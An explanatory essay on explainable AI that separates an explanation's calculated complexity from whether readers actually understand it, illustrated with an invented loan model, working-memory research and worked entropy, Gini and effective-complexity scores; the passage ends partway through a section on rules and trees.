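# Explanation complexity and user comprehension in explainable AI

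## Two questions to ask of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. Such explanations are needed because many models learn their behaviour from data. A deep neural network can predict very well even though nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can tell from its millions of parameters why it made a given prediction. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the wish for machines whose reasoning people can follow to a 1958 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, and date the abbreviation XAI to 2004. Interest grew after DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, took up the subject, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of May 2018 put more weight on accounting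 for automated decisions.

In explainable AI, an explanation is whatever a reader sees about why the model gave its output, such as a list of weighted features, a set of rules or a chart. How complex an explanation is and whether its reader understood it are separate questions, but they are easily confused. A computer can measure complexity by counting features or rules, while measuring understanding requires testing a person. Many evaluations measure only complexity but present the result as evidence of understanding.

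### A refused loan

Suppose a bank lets a model decide on loans from four inputs, or *features*: income, debt, years employed and late payments. The model adds up a score

$$s = 4 + \frac{\text{income} - 36}{4} - \frac{\text{debt} - 10}{3} + \frac{\text{years} - 4}{2} - (\text{late payments} - 1)$$

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and it accepts anyone who scores zero or more. The average applicant earns $36,000, owes $10,000, has four years in the job and one late payment, and so scores 4. Banks often use models far more tangled than this invented one, but its plainness makes it possible to check any explanation against the truth.

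An applicant earns $40,000, owes $25,000, has worked for two years and has paid late three times. The score is 4 + 1 − 5 − 1 − 2 = −3, and the model rejects the application. The bank could explain the rejection in several ways.

It could send a **feature attribution**, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to this one output. Relative to the average applicant, debt contributes −5, late payments −2, years employed −1, and income +1. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for computing such numbers when the model has no convenient formula.

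It could send a **rule**: IF debt is above $20,000 AND there are two or more late payments, THEN refuse. A rule like this is a small, readable model that stands in for the real one.

Or it could send a **counterfactual**, a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to change: with $16,000 of debt instead of $25,000, the model would have accepted you. (The debt term then costs two points instead of five, and the score comes to exactly zero.)

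All of these are *local* explanations, because they concern one decision; a *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate local explanation with a rejected loan application. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human subjects, also lists other forms of explanation, including free text and explanations built from higher-level concepts, such as a visual pattern that recurs across many images.

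### Five quantities that can change separately

*Explanation complexity* is a quantity calculated from the explanation alone, without knowing who the applicant is. It may be the explanation's length or how widely its weights are spread, which can be measured with an entropy formula. The attribution above has four numbers, the rule has two conditions and the counterfactual has one change.

*Workload* is the mental effort of using the explanation, which many papers call cognitive load. Researchers measure it by time or by questionnaire. If the bank's software prints "DELQ_12M" instead of "late payments", the list still has four numbers with the same values, so its complexity does not change. The applicant's workload rises, however, because the list takes longer to understand.

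*Comprehension* is what a particular reader correctly understands from the explanation, and performance on questions or tasks is the evidence for it. Two applicants might receive the same four numbers. One sees that debt counted most against them, while the other misreads "late payments: −2" as a record of two late payments. Their comprehension differs even though the explanation is equally complex. Workload can also vary independently. Two people may both answer every question about the list correctly, but one may need ten seconds and the other two minutes.

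*Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose a software fault swaps two entries, so that the list attributes −5 to years employed and only −1 to debt. The list still contains the same four values, so any measure based on its length or spread is unchanged. An applicant can comprehend this list perfectly and correctly report that it attributes the refusal mostly to a short employment record. But if the applicant acts on it by staying in the job for three more years, with everything else unchanged, the score rises only to −1.5 and the model refuses again.

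In that case, the applicant had a poor *understanding of the model*, which is how well a reader's beliefs match what the model does. Schwalbe and Finzel make much the same distinction. They separate how accurately a person's mental picture matches the explanation from how accurately it matches the thing explained, and they call the latter "effectiveness". Someone can understand a misleading explanation well and still have a false picture of the model, and better readers are misled more reliably.

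The rule has a less obvious version of the problem. It gives the right output for this applicant. If somebody with the same debt, late payments and two years in work earns $60,000, the model gives them a score of 2 and accepts, but a reader who fully understands the rule will predict a refusal.

A more complex explanation can also improve understanding without changing faithfulness. Suppose the bank adds a fifth line, "postcode: 0", which is true because the model ignores postcodes. An applicant who suspected that their address had counted against them now knows that it didn't.

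Readers cannot reliably judge faithfulness on their own. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, a person cannot confidently tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model itself behaves oddly. An attribution that counts a high income *against* the applicant might come from a bug in the explainer or from a bad model. Finding out which requires comparing the explanation with the model, just as finding out whether readers understand an explanation requires testing them.

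### Evaluation with and without people

The usual way of sorting evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. They define interpretability as a system's ability to explain itself in terms a person can understand, and in 2017 they complained that researchers had little agreement on how to establish it. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models that use few features, and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied largely on knowing a good explanation when one sees it, and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

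*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal definition of interpretability as a *proxy*, an easily obtained substitute for the measure that matters. Counting the features in the loan attribution is an evaluation of this type, as are all complexity scores.

*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on real people doing simplified tasks. The bank might recruit members of the public online, show them a made-up applicant and an explanation, and ask what the model would decide. Lay participants are more numerous than experts and cost less. The experimenter can also hold the difficulty of the task constant.

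*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, or on a shortened version of it. Here loan officers would use the explanations while handling actual files, and the study would measure whether they catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagine a lawyer using the system's output in a lending discrimination case. They ask that such studies include a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

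Comprehension tests belong to the two levels that involve people, but studies at those levels also measure other things. A loan officer may make better decisions with an explanation on the screen for reasons that have little to do with understanding it.

Functionally grounded evaluation, which uses proxies instead of people, is sometimes the right choice. Experiments on people take time and money and need ethical approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies for methods that are still immature or where human experiments would be unethical. They consider proxies most appropriate, though, once somebody has validated the class of model, or the measure, on people. Their two examples of sound functionally grounded work are improving the accuracy of a model already proven interpretable and showing that a new method yields sparser results than its rivals, where *sparsity* means using few features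 or putting most weight on a few. They note in brackets that each example assumes someone has run the human experiments. Without those experiments, a sparser result doesn't show that people will understand the explanation better.

They also doubted that one proxy could serve every purpose, and asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical examples). In the loan case, an explanation might name two features or point to two past applicants whom the model treated in the same way. Both explanations contain two items, but each applicant comes with an income, a debt, an employment record and a payment history, so a reader may not handle two applicants as easily as two features. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real tasks as an open problem.

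The three levels are still in use. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining explanations, places its own test with domain experts closest to the application-grounded level. It argues that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee an explanation that people can use. Most evaluation takes place at the level without people, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). That paper cites a finding that 97% of a set of recent articles pointed to the benefit of explanations for users, but most of them ran no user study. It also cites a review of 381 XAI papers in which only 5% explicitly took on a deeper evaluation of the methods. These figures are second-hand and "deeper evaluation" is a loose category, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap they show is wide enough that some error would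 not close it.

### How the two questions get merged

Researchers often label a complexity score "comprehensibility". This makes the shortage of user studies more than a gap in the research, because readers may assume the score measures how well users understand an explanation.

The plainest case is in Hsieh, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI*. They define comprehensibility as how easily a human user can understand and interpret an explanation. To put a number on it, they offer "explanation simplicity":

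$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Complexity}(E)}$$

Here the complexity of an explanation *E* may be the number of features in it, the length of its text or the depth of a decision tree, and the guide takes a higher ES to indicate a more comprehensible explanation. If complexity is the number of features, the loan attribution scores 1/5, the rule 1/3 and the counterfactual 1/2. The faulty attribution, with debt and years employed swapped, also scores 1/5. A correct attribution written in Finnish gets the same score, whether or not the applicant reads Finnish. The guide does list user studies as another way to measure comprehensibility, and it says the property is subjective and varies with the user's expertise, but the formula includes none of this.

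*Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023), a paper on recommender systems in education, instead treats complexity and workload as the same thing. It defines an explanation's complexity as a measure of the effort required to understand it, then calculates that effort as a linear function of the number of IF-THEN clauses. A rule with a single clause, such as the loan rule, scores 0. By this definition, the loan rule takes the least effort for every reader, including one who doesn't know the financial meaning of "debt".

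Surveys merge the two questions mainly in their headings. Among the measures that require people, Schwalbe and Finzel list "interpretability or comprehensibility, or complexity", which they note mostly rests on users' own reports of whether the information made sense to them. Among the measures that need no people, they list "architectural complexity", such as the number of features or rules, which is meant to approximate the complexity a person perceives. They thus distinguish the calculated quantity from the human one but use the same word for both, so a reader who looks up "complexity" may find either. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the goals of explanation into a technical group and an interpretability group, which concerns how people perceive and understand explanations. They put parsimony, meaning brevity, in the interpretability group, yet the most common way of scoring it, for which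 they give 51 references, is the size of the explanation, which involves neither a reader nor the model. They also call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help them.

Language models now do some of this scoring, and their instructions also merge complexity with comprehensibility. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) had four multimodal models classify images and explain their answers in forms ranging from free text to formal logic. A fifth model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The scale for comprehensibility runs from "Highly complex" to "No complexity", and the four models averaged between 4.58 and 4.79 on it. Three researchers also graded 192 of the trials on the same scales, and their grades correlated with the judge's above 0.60 on six of the nine qualities. This is useful evidence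 that the judge applies the scales much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether readers understand the explanations correctly.

It is still legitimate to count an explanation's parts. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) does this more carefully, explicitly treating the number of "information units" as a proxy for whether an explanation is compact enough not to overwhelm, since that depends on the reader. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes something like a nutrition label, with separate entries for accuracy, elaborateness, faithfulness and interpretability, and different ideal values for different audiences. On such a label, the bank's rule could be brief and readable but still score poorly on faithfulness.

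Testing explanations on people does not by itself resolve the confusion, because researchers can ask them the wrong thing. Many of the health-care studies collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) measured understanding by asking participants whether they had understood, or whether a chart was easy to interpret. At least one used a more robust measure. After participants had seen the explanation, the researchers asked them how important they thought each feature was, then calculated how far their answers were from the feature's importance in the model.

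## Why short explanations are expected to be easier to understand

If the bank replaces its four-input model with one that uses forty inputs, and sends the refused applicant forty numbers instead of four, most people would expect the applicant to learn less from the longer letter. Research on memory and on how people judge explanations gives some support to that expectation, though most of it is not about reading explanations. Researchers appeal to this research when they treat a low complexity score as a good thing.

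### How much people can hold in mind

*Working memory* is the small store of information that a person keeps available while thinking, such as a phone number they are about to dial. The best-known estimate of its size comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). People can repeat back a list of about seven items, and Miller wanted to know what sets this limit.

Miller had expected the amount of information to limit how many items people can hold in immediate memory. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so the seven digits people can recall carry about 23 bits. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so people should recall only two or three words. When the psychologist J. R. M. Hayes ran the test, they recalled about five. They also recalled only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit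 each, rather than the expected 23. The number of items evidently mattered far more than how much information each one contained. Miller called such an item a *chunk*, meaning a familiar unit that the person handles as one thing.

Later work lowered the number. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed experiments that prevent people from rehearsing or grouping items, and concluded that adults then hold three to five chunks, or about four on average. Miller didn't object. In an email reproduced in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015), he recalled suspecting as early as 1954 that people reached seven by rehearsing the first items and adding the last ones, which were still echoing in their heads.

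Readers must keep earlier points in mind while they take in later ones, which is hard because working memory is small. A reader who loses a point has to go back or settle for a shallower understanding of the whole. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures*, a psychological analysis of slide shows, includes this idea in its "Principle of Limited Capacity": people will not understand a message that makes them retain or process too much. Its sources include the educational psychologist John Sweller, whose cognitive load theory applies the limits of working memory to teaching. Sweller separates the effort that the material itself requires from the effort that poor presentation adds, and he advises teachers to remove the latter. Printing "DELQ_12M" instead of "late payments" adds avoidable effort, and including thirty-six lines that the applicant has no use for is usually argued to do the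 same.

Conway and Engle, in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity*, gave 48 people tasks that combined remembering words with other mental work, and adjusted that work so that everyone found it equally hard. The people who recalled more words still comprehended better. This suggests that working memory is relevant to comprehension, but it can't show that shortening a text helps, because the study compared people rather than texts of different lengths.

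A memory experiment in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) suggests how people might misremember a long feature attribution. Participants memorised lists of words, then had to recall one word that Oberauer picked at random. They made more errors as the lists grew, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one belonged. If the result carries over to features and their numbers, an applicant with forty lines to remember would recall that debt and late payments both appeared, but mix up which of them took off five points.

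### Reasons to prefer fewer causes

People also seem to like simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases each cause only one. When she asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease.

Preferring the single disease could be good reasoning, because catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single one, and over a third of the students still found the single disease more satisfying. Across all the versions, the students as a group chose as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

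Philosophers of science justify leaving out details that make no difference to what is being explained, regardless of who reads the explanation. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice wrote in 2014 about minimal models, which omit most of the detail of the systems they explain. For example, a drastically simplified model of a fluid can explain how real fluids flow, because most facts about the molecules make no difference to the flow.

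The loan case shows how this might work for a single decision. If the applicant had owed an average amount, the score would have been 2 and the bank would have accepted. Setting any other single feature to its average leaves the refusal in place, so "your debt" looks like a good two-word explanation. The bank would also have accepted if years employed and late payments had both been average, since the score would then have been exactly zero. Choosing the features that make a difference therefore doesn't always lead to one shortest list, and the list may not be short. If thirty of the forty features in the bigger model make a difference to the outcome, the philosophical argument gives no reason to mention only four of them.

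### From a limit on people to a score for explanations

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) argue that an explanation "should not be complex (i.e., use few features)" because people cannot process much information at once. In support, they cite Batterman and Rice's argument for minimal explanations, which contain only relevant and representative features. They make low complexity one of three criteria for a good attribution, alongside faithfulness and low sensitivity, which means that the explanation should change little when the input changes little. One of their methods for lowering complexity starts from an existing attribution and moves its numbers step by step towards the average of several attributions, for as long as the complexity keeps falling.

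The citation combines two separate arguments, one about limited memory and one about irrelevant detail. A detail that makes no difference is irrelevant even to a reader with a perfect memory. The memory argument supports shortening an explanation only down to the limit. If people can hold four items in memory, that is a reason to cut forty features to four, but not to cut four to two. A memory limit therefore doesn't justify a score that improves with every reduction. Bhatt and colleagues are more cautious in their wording, writing that an explanation using all the features "may be too difficult" for the user, especially when there are many.

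Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had drawn on much the same psychology in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, but reached a more limited conclusion. They cite Miller and Lombrozo, and take Miller's work to suggest that explanations should respect some kind of capacity limit. But they argue that answering questions such as "how sparse?" requires experiments on machine learning explanations, which they then ran.

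Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) still make this assumption in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They describe complexity metrics as measuring how comprehensible an explanation is, "given the premise" that sparser attributions are more informative to people because they reduce cognitive load. This is indeed a premise, since it assumes both that less complex explanations reduce cognitive load and that reducing cognitive load improves comprehension, and either assumption could be wrong.

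### A feature is not a chunk

Miller's limit applies to chunks, and what counts as a chunk depends on what the person has learned. Someone new to Morse code hears each dot and dash as a separate chunk. With practice, they hear letters, then words, then phrases as chunks, so they can remember a much longer message with about the same number of chunks.

Miller also describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who found that 20 people could repeat about nine binary digits. He taught them to rename groups of digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0, and after five or ten minutes of study they could all remember more. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about forty. Counting the digits would not have predicted this difference between Smith and a beginner.

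*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people learned some words as pairs. When the experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, participants recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or learned pairs. Learning the pairs therefore doubled the number of words they could recall, from about three to about six.

Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. In his example, a reader who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" can treat it as four chunks instead of twelve letters. Layout can also create chunks. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks*, notes that people group items that look alike or sit close together, so a designer may be able to make a list easier to handle without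 removing anything.

Now suppose the bank replaces income and debt with a single line, "debt-to-income ratio: 0.63". A loan officer reads the ratio as one familiar quantity, but an applicant who doesn't know the term has to work out that it means debt divided by income, then wonder whether 0.63 is high. Counting features misses this difference, because the list is one feature shorter for both of them.

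In explainable AI, Lage and colleagues use the term *cognitive chunk* for a combination of input conditions that can recur in a set of rules, with or without a name. For example, the bank could define "overstretched" as having debt above $20,000 and two or more late payments, and then use the word in several rules. That would count as one chunk for every reader. In Miller's sense, a chunk is a group of items that a reader handles as one unit, so "overstretched" becomes a chunk only once the reader has learned it. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that a new definition can shorten an explanation but also gives the reader another idea to process. Their chunk count therefore measures the complexity of an explanation, and experiments are needed to test whether it predicts performance.

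### The letter stays on the table

The applicant can keep the letter and reread it, whereas in a memory experiment the list disappears before the person answers. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can report what they have in mind and then take in more from the display. The limit of four would apply much more directly if a bank clerk read the forty numbers out over the phone.

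Miller himself apparently made the same objection. In a first-person account on Edward Tufte's website, titled *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, a writer who is evidently Miller describes learning that the billboard industry was using his number seven. He was shocked enough to write a long letter, which the industry's monthly journal printed. He argued that the limits he had described, on immediate recall and on telling apart simple stimuli such as pitches, had nothing to do with "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text". In emails to Cowan, Miller also mentioned the billboard episode and complained about people who over-generalised the paper without having read it.

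This means that neither seven nor four is the maximum number of lines a person can understand. Working memory still matters, because the page shows the numbers but not the reader's intermediate results. To check that the original attribution adds up to a refusal, the applicant has to start from the average score of 4 and keep a running total through 5, 0, −1 and −3. Forty lines would take forty steps, and an applicant who lost count would have to start again or write the totals down. The applicant may still get the right answer, but it will take longer.

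### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Lombrozo asked people which explanation was most satisfying, not how well they understood it, and her data show that a preference for simplicity can come from a mistake. In the experiment with 144 students, 17 gave reasons which suggested that they had misunderstood the information. Some of them thought, for instance, that a disease which doesn't cause purple spots must prevent them. All 17 had chosen the simpler explanation, partly because such a misreading rules out the two-disease answer.

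Preferring simple explanations may also distort people's later beliefs. In a further experiment, Lombrozo found that people who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. But people gave up the preference when the probabilities unambiguously favoured the complex explanation.

The preference for simplicity also varies with how causes and effects fit together. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference was strongest when one or two causes had to account for two independent effects, as with the alien. It was only modest when either one cause or two causes acting together could produce a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. A refused loan, with several features behind one outcome, looks more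 like the single-effect case, where the preference was modest.

More fundamentally, the one-disease and two-disease explanations are rival accounts of what is wrong with the alien, so choosing between them means deciding which is true. A two-line and a four-line attribution of the same refusal aren't rivals in this way, because the shorter one may just be the longer one with lines missing. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, and her results are little evidence of how many of a known set of causes a letter should list.

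### Effort without a magic number

Psychologists have not agreed on a single figure for working memory capacity, even in simple memory tasks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects results in which people held about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. These differences matter here because an attribution might show words, digits and coloured bars together. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) were still comparing a model with four units against one with seven, and described how to assess the limit as a matter of debate.

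Psychologists also disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two competing theories. On the "slots" theory, people hold roughly four items precisely and guess the rest. On the "resource" theory, there is no maximum, but each added item makes memory of all the items less precise. The difference matters for complexity scores because the resource theory would give some support to the idea that each cut helps a little, whereas the slots theory implies that cuts below the limit don't help. Neither theory establishes how many features a reader can understand on a page that stays in view.

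The psychology supports the expectation that detail the reader doesn't need adds to their workload. It takes time to read and makes it harder to compare and add up the parts that matter, and this effect is probably greatest when the reader knows little about the subject or cannot look back. This is a good reason for the bank to hesitate before sending forty numbers to a refused applicant, but not a reason to prefer three numbers to five.

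## How explanation complexity is calculated

Researchers have not agreed on what a complexity score should count. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups, and the group for an explanation's size is the third largest, with 51 references. The two larger groups are tests on data where researchers already know the right explanation (119 references) and tests of how the output changes when researchers alter the inputs an explanation marks as important (75). Half of the groups have five references or fewer. The review counts works that proposed a measure or a variant of one, so the 51 references don't show how often size scores have been used.

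The size group contains several different measures. The review's online catalogue, hosted by DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), lists 21 works that count rules or the conditions in them and 11 that measure decision trees by depth, nodes or leaves. For feature attributions, five works count the features above some threshold, three use entropy and one uses the Gini index. Two works use the explanation's file size in bytes, assuming that a sparse explanation compresses better. For free text, the catalogue suggests counting words or sentences but cites no work that does so. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few evaluation measures of any kind have a clear threshold for what counts as good.

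The loan model lets us compare these scores by hand. The original applicant's attribution was debt −5, late payments −2, years employed −1 and income +1. Suppose the bank refuses two more people. Ben owes $31,000 and is slightly worse than average on everything else, so his attribution is debt −7, late payments −1, years employed −1 and income −1. Carla owes $16,000, has paid late three times, has just started her job and has an average income, so hers is debt −2, late payments −2, years employed −2 and income 0.

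### Counting features

The most obvious score is the number of features with a non-zero attribution. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses this as a basic measure of complexity. Ben's and the original applicant's explanations each score 4, and Carla's scores 3.

A well-known weakness of this count is that it treats an infinitesimal value the same as a large one. Hurley and Rickard (2008) point this out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a signal processing paper, and consider the count useless for noisy data. If Carla's income had been $36,004 instead of $36,000, it would have contributed only a thousandth of a point but raised her count to 4.

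The usual remedy is to count only features above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. For the original applicant, a threshold of half a point gives four features, 1.5 points gives two and 3 points gives one. The threshold can also change which of two explanations is simpler. With no threshold, Carla's explanation is simpler than Ben's because it has three features and his has four. At 1.5 points, Ben's is simpler because it has only one feature left, while Carla's still has three. One way to avoid this problem, included in DFKI's catalogue, is to combine the counts from many thresholds into a curve.

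### Entropy

Bhatt and colleagues avoid the threshold by measuring how widely the attribution is spread. They drop the signs, divide each number by the total so that the results add up to 1, and take the entropy of these shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $d$ is the number of features, and a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Ben's numbers add up to 10 without their signs, so his shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The share of 0.7 adds 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 to the entropy, and each share of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23. The total is 0.94 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. (Miller's bits come from logarithms to base 2.)

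The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight. It is highest when every feature has the same weight. For four features, this maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. Bhatt and colleagues consider an explanation with equal weights complex even if it is faithful.

An entropy in nats is hard to picture, but raising *e* to that power converts it to a number of equally weighted features. Carla's three equal shares have an entropy of 1.10, and $e^{1.10}$ is 3. Ben's entropy of 0.94 corresponds to about 2.6 features. The original applicant's shares of 5/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9 have an entropy of 1.15, which corresponds to about 3.2 features.

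So Ben's explanation is simpler than Carla's by entropy, although it names more features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties of explanations, describes the entropy score as convenient to compute but notes that it may or may not match how people think of complexity.

### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to describe how unequally a population's wealth is distributed. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to attributions, with features in place of people and absolute attributions in place of wealth. They adapt the formula from Hurley and Rickard, and the two versions match. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest, it is

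$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+\frac{1}{2}}{d}$$

For four features, the fraction takes the values 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so smaller shares get larger multipliers. Ben's sorted shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Multiplying each share by its fraction and adding the results gives 0.0875 + 0.0625 + 0.0375 + 0.0875 = 0.275, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45. Equal shares give an index of 0. A higher Gini index means a sparser explanation, whereas a higher entropy means a more complex one.

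When a single feature has all the weight, only the last term of the sum remains, so the index for $d$ features is $1 - 1/d$, or 0.75 for four features. Chalasani and colleagues give the value as 1.0, and *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) repeats this. The difference is negligible for an image with tens of thousands of pixels, but the index cannot get near 1 for loan data with only a few features.

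Chalasani and colleagues also make a mistake when they describe the index graphically. The graph plots the cumulative share of the weight against the fraction of features, with features ordered from smallest weight to largest. They equate the index with 0.5 minus the area under this curve, which would halve every value. Hurley and Rickard correctly give it as twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

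Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index because it was the only one of fifteen sparsity measures to pass all six of their tests. Four of the tests come from research on wealth inequality and keep its financial terms. The score must fall when money moves from the rich to the poor ("Robin Hood") or when everyone receives the same extra amount ("Rising Tide"). It must stay the same when all wealth is multiplied by a constant or when the population is merged with an identical copy of itself ("Cloning"). It must rise when people with no wealth are added ("Babies"), and it must eventually rise as one person gets richer and richer ("Bill Gates").

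These requirements make sense for a signal, but cloning and babies give odd results for an explanation that somebody has to read. Suppose the bank's forty-input model produces a letter that repeats Ben's pattern ten times, with ten features at seven points and thirty at one point. Because of cloning, the Gini index is still 0.45, the same as for the four-line letter, while the entropy rises from 0.94 to 3.24. DFKI's catalogue lists the Gini index as a measure of size, but the index measures only how unequal the weights are.

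The babies test causes the opposite problem. When the bank added "postcode: 0" to the original applicant's letter, the letter became one line longer. Its entropy stayed at 1.15, because a zero share contributes nothing, but its Gini index rose from 0.36 to 0.49, which makes the longer letter considerably simpler by that measure. Chalasani and colleagues faced a similar effect in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Most of each image is black, so even an ordinary model's attributions can have a high Gini index. They therefore compared models by how much the index improved over an ordinarily trained model. The gains they report for adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately altered to mislead it, range from 0.06 to 0.17. Adding a row of black pixels could change the index without changing anything a person would want explained.

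### Effective complexity

Counts, entropy and the Gini index all work on the list of numbers alone. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose a score that uses the model, which they call *effective complexity*. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that have to stay fixed for the output to remain about the same while the other features vary:

$$k^* = \min k \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(y^*, f\right) \mid \text{top } k \text{ features fixed}\right] < \varepsilon$$

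Here $y^*$ is the model's original output, $\ell$ is a penalty for departing from it, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average penalty the evaluator will accept.

For the loan model, the penalty is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average penalty is the probability that the decision changes. Suppose that each free feature is equally likely to add or subtract one point, and that the evaluator tolerates a 20% chance of a change. Fixing only the original applicant's debt gives a score of −1 before the other three features are added, and the bank accepts half the time. Fixing late payments too gives a starting score of −3. The remaining two features can add at most two points, so the refusal is certain, and the effective complexity is 2.

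Ben's debt alone gives him a score of −3. The bank accepts him only if all three other features add a point, which has a probability of one in eight, so his effective complexity is 1. Carla needs three features held fixed, because with only two of them fixed her score starts at zero and the bank accepts her three times out of four.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez regard an explanation with low effective complexity as both simple and broad. For example, almost anybody with Ben's debt would also be refused, whatever else is true of them. They add that such an explanation loses some accuracy in detail, because the features it leaves out have small effects.

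The score depends on several choices besides the explanation. With a tolerance of 10%, Ben's effective complexity would be 2. The score also depends on whether the free features vary independently, as above, or together, as they would if people with low incomes also tended to pay late. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow either, depending on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

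### The same refusals in a different order

The table adds two more refusals, one in which all four features take off two points and one in which debt takes off five points and the other three features are average. A lower number means a simpler explanation in every column except the Gini index. The effective complexity figures use the 20% tolerance.

| Debt, late payments, years, income | Non-zero features | Features above 1.5 points | Entropy | Gini index | Effective complexity |
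|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −2, −1, +1 (original applicant) | 4 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 2 |
| −7, −1, −1, −1 (Ben) | 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1 |
| −2, −2, −2, 0 (Carla) | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 3 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 (equal weights) | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 3 |
| −5, 0, 0, 0 (debt only) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 |

Carla has the simplest explanation of the three named applicants by the plain count, but Ben has the simplest by every other measure in the table. Entropy and the Gini index also rank Carla's explanation and the original applicant's differently. Carla's is simpler by entropy because it leaves out one feature, but more complex by the Gini index because the three remaining features have equal weight. Both calculations are correct, but the word "sparsity" covers two different kinds of simplicity, having few features and having most of the weight on one feature.

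The measures differ most for the debt-only refusal. Its attribution is the simplest possible by plain count, entropy and the Gini index, but its effective complexity is the highest possible. The applicant missed acceptance by one point, so a slight improvement in one feature would have changed the decision. Income, years and late payments have zero attribution because they were average, but the refusal still depended on none of them being better than average.

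### Rules and trees

Rules and decision trees have no weights, so researchers count their parts. The bank's rule for refusing anyone with debt above $20,000 and two or more late payments counts as one rule with two conditions. Drawn as a tree, it starts with a question about debt, followed by one about late payments if the debt is high. The tree has a depth of 2 (the number of questions on its longest path) and three leaves (endpoints).

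Reading a rule off each leaf gives three rules:

- IF debt is $20,000 or less, THEN accept.
- IF debt is above $20,000 AND there are fewer than two late payments, THEN accept.
- IF debt is above $20,000 AND there are two or more late payments, THEN refuse.

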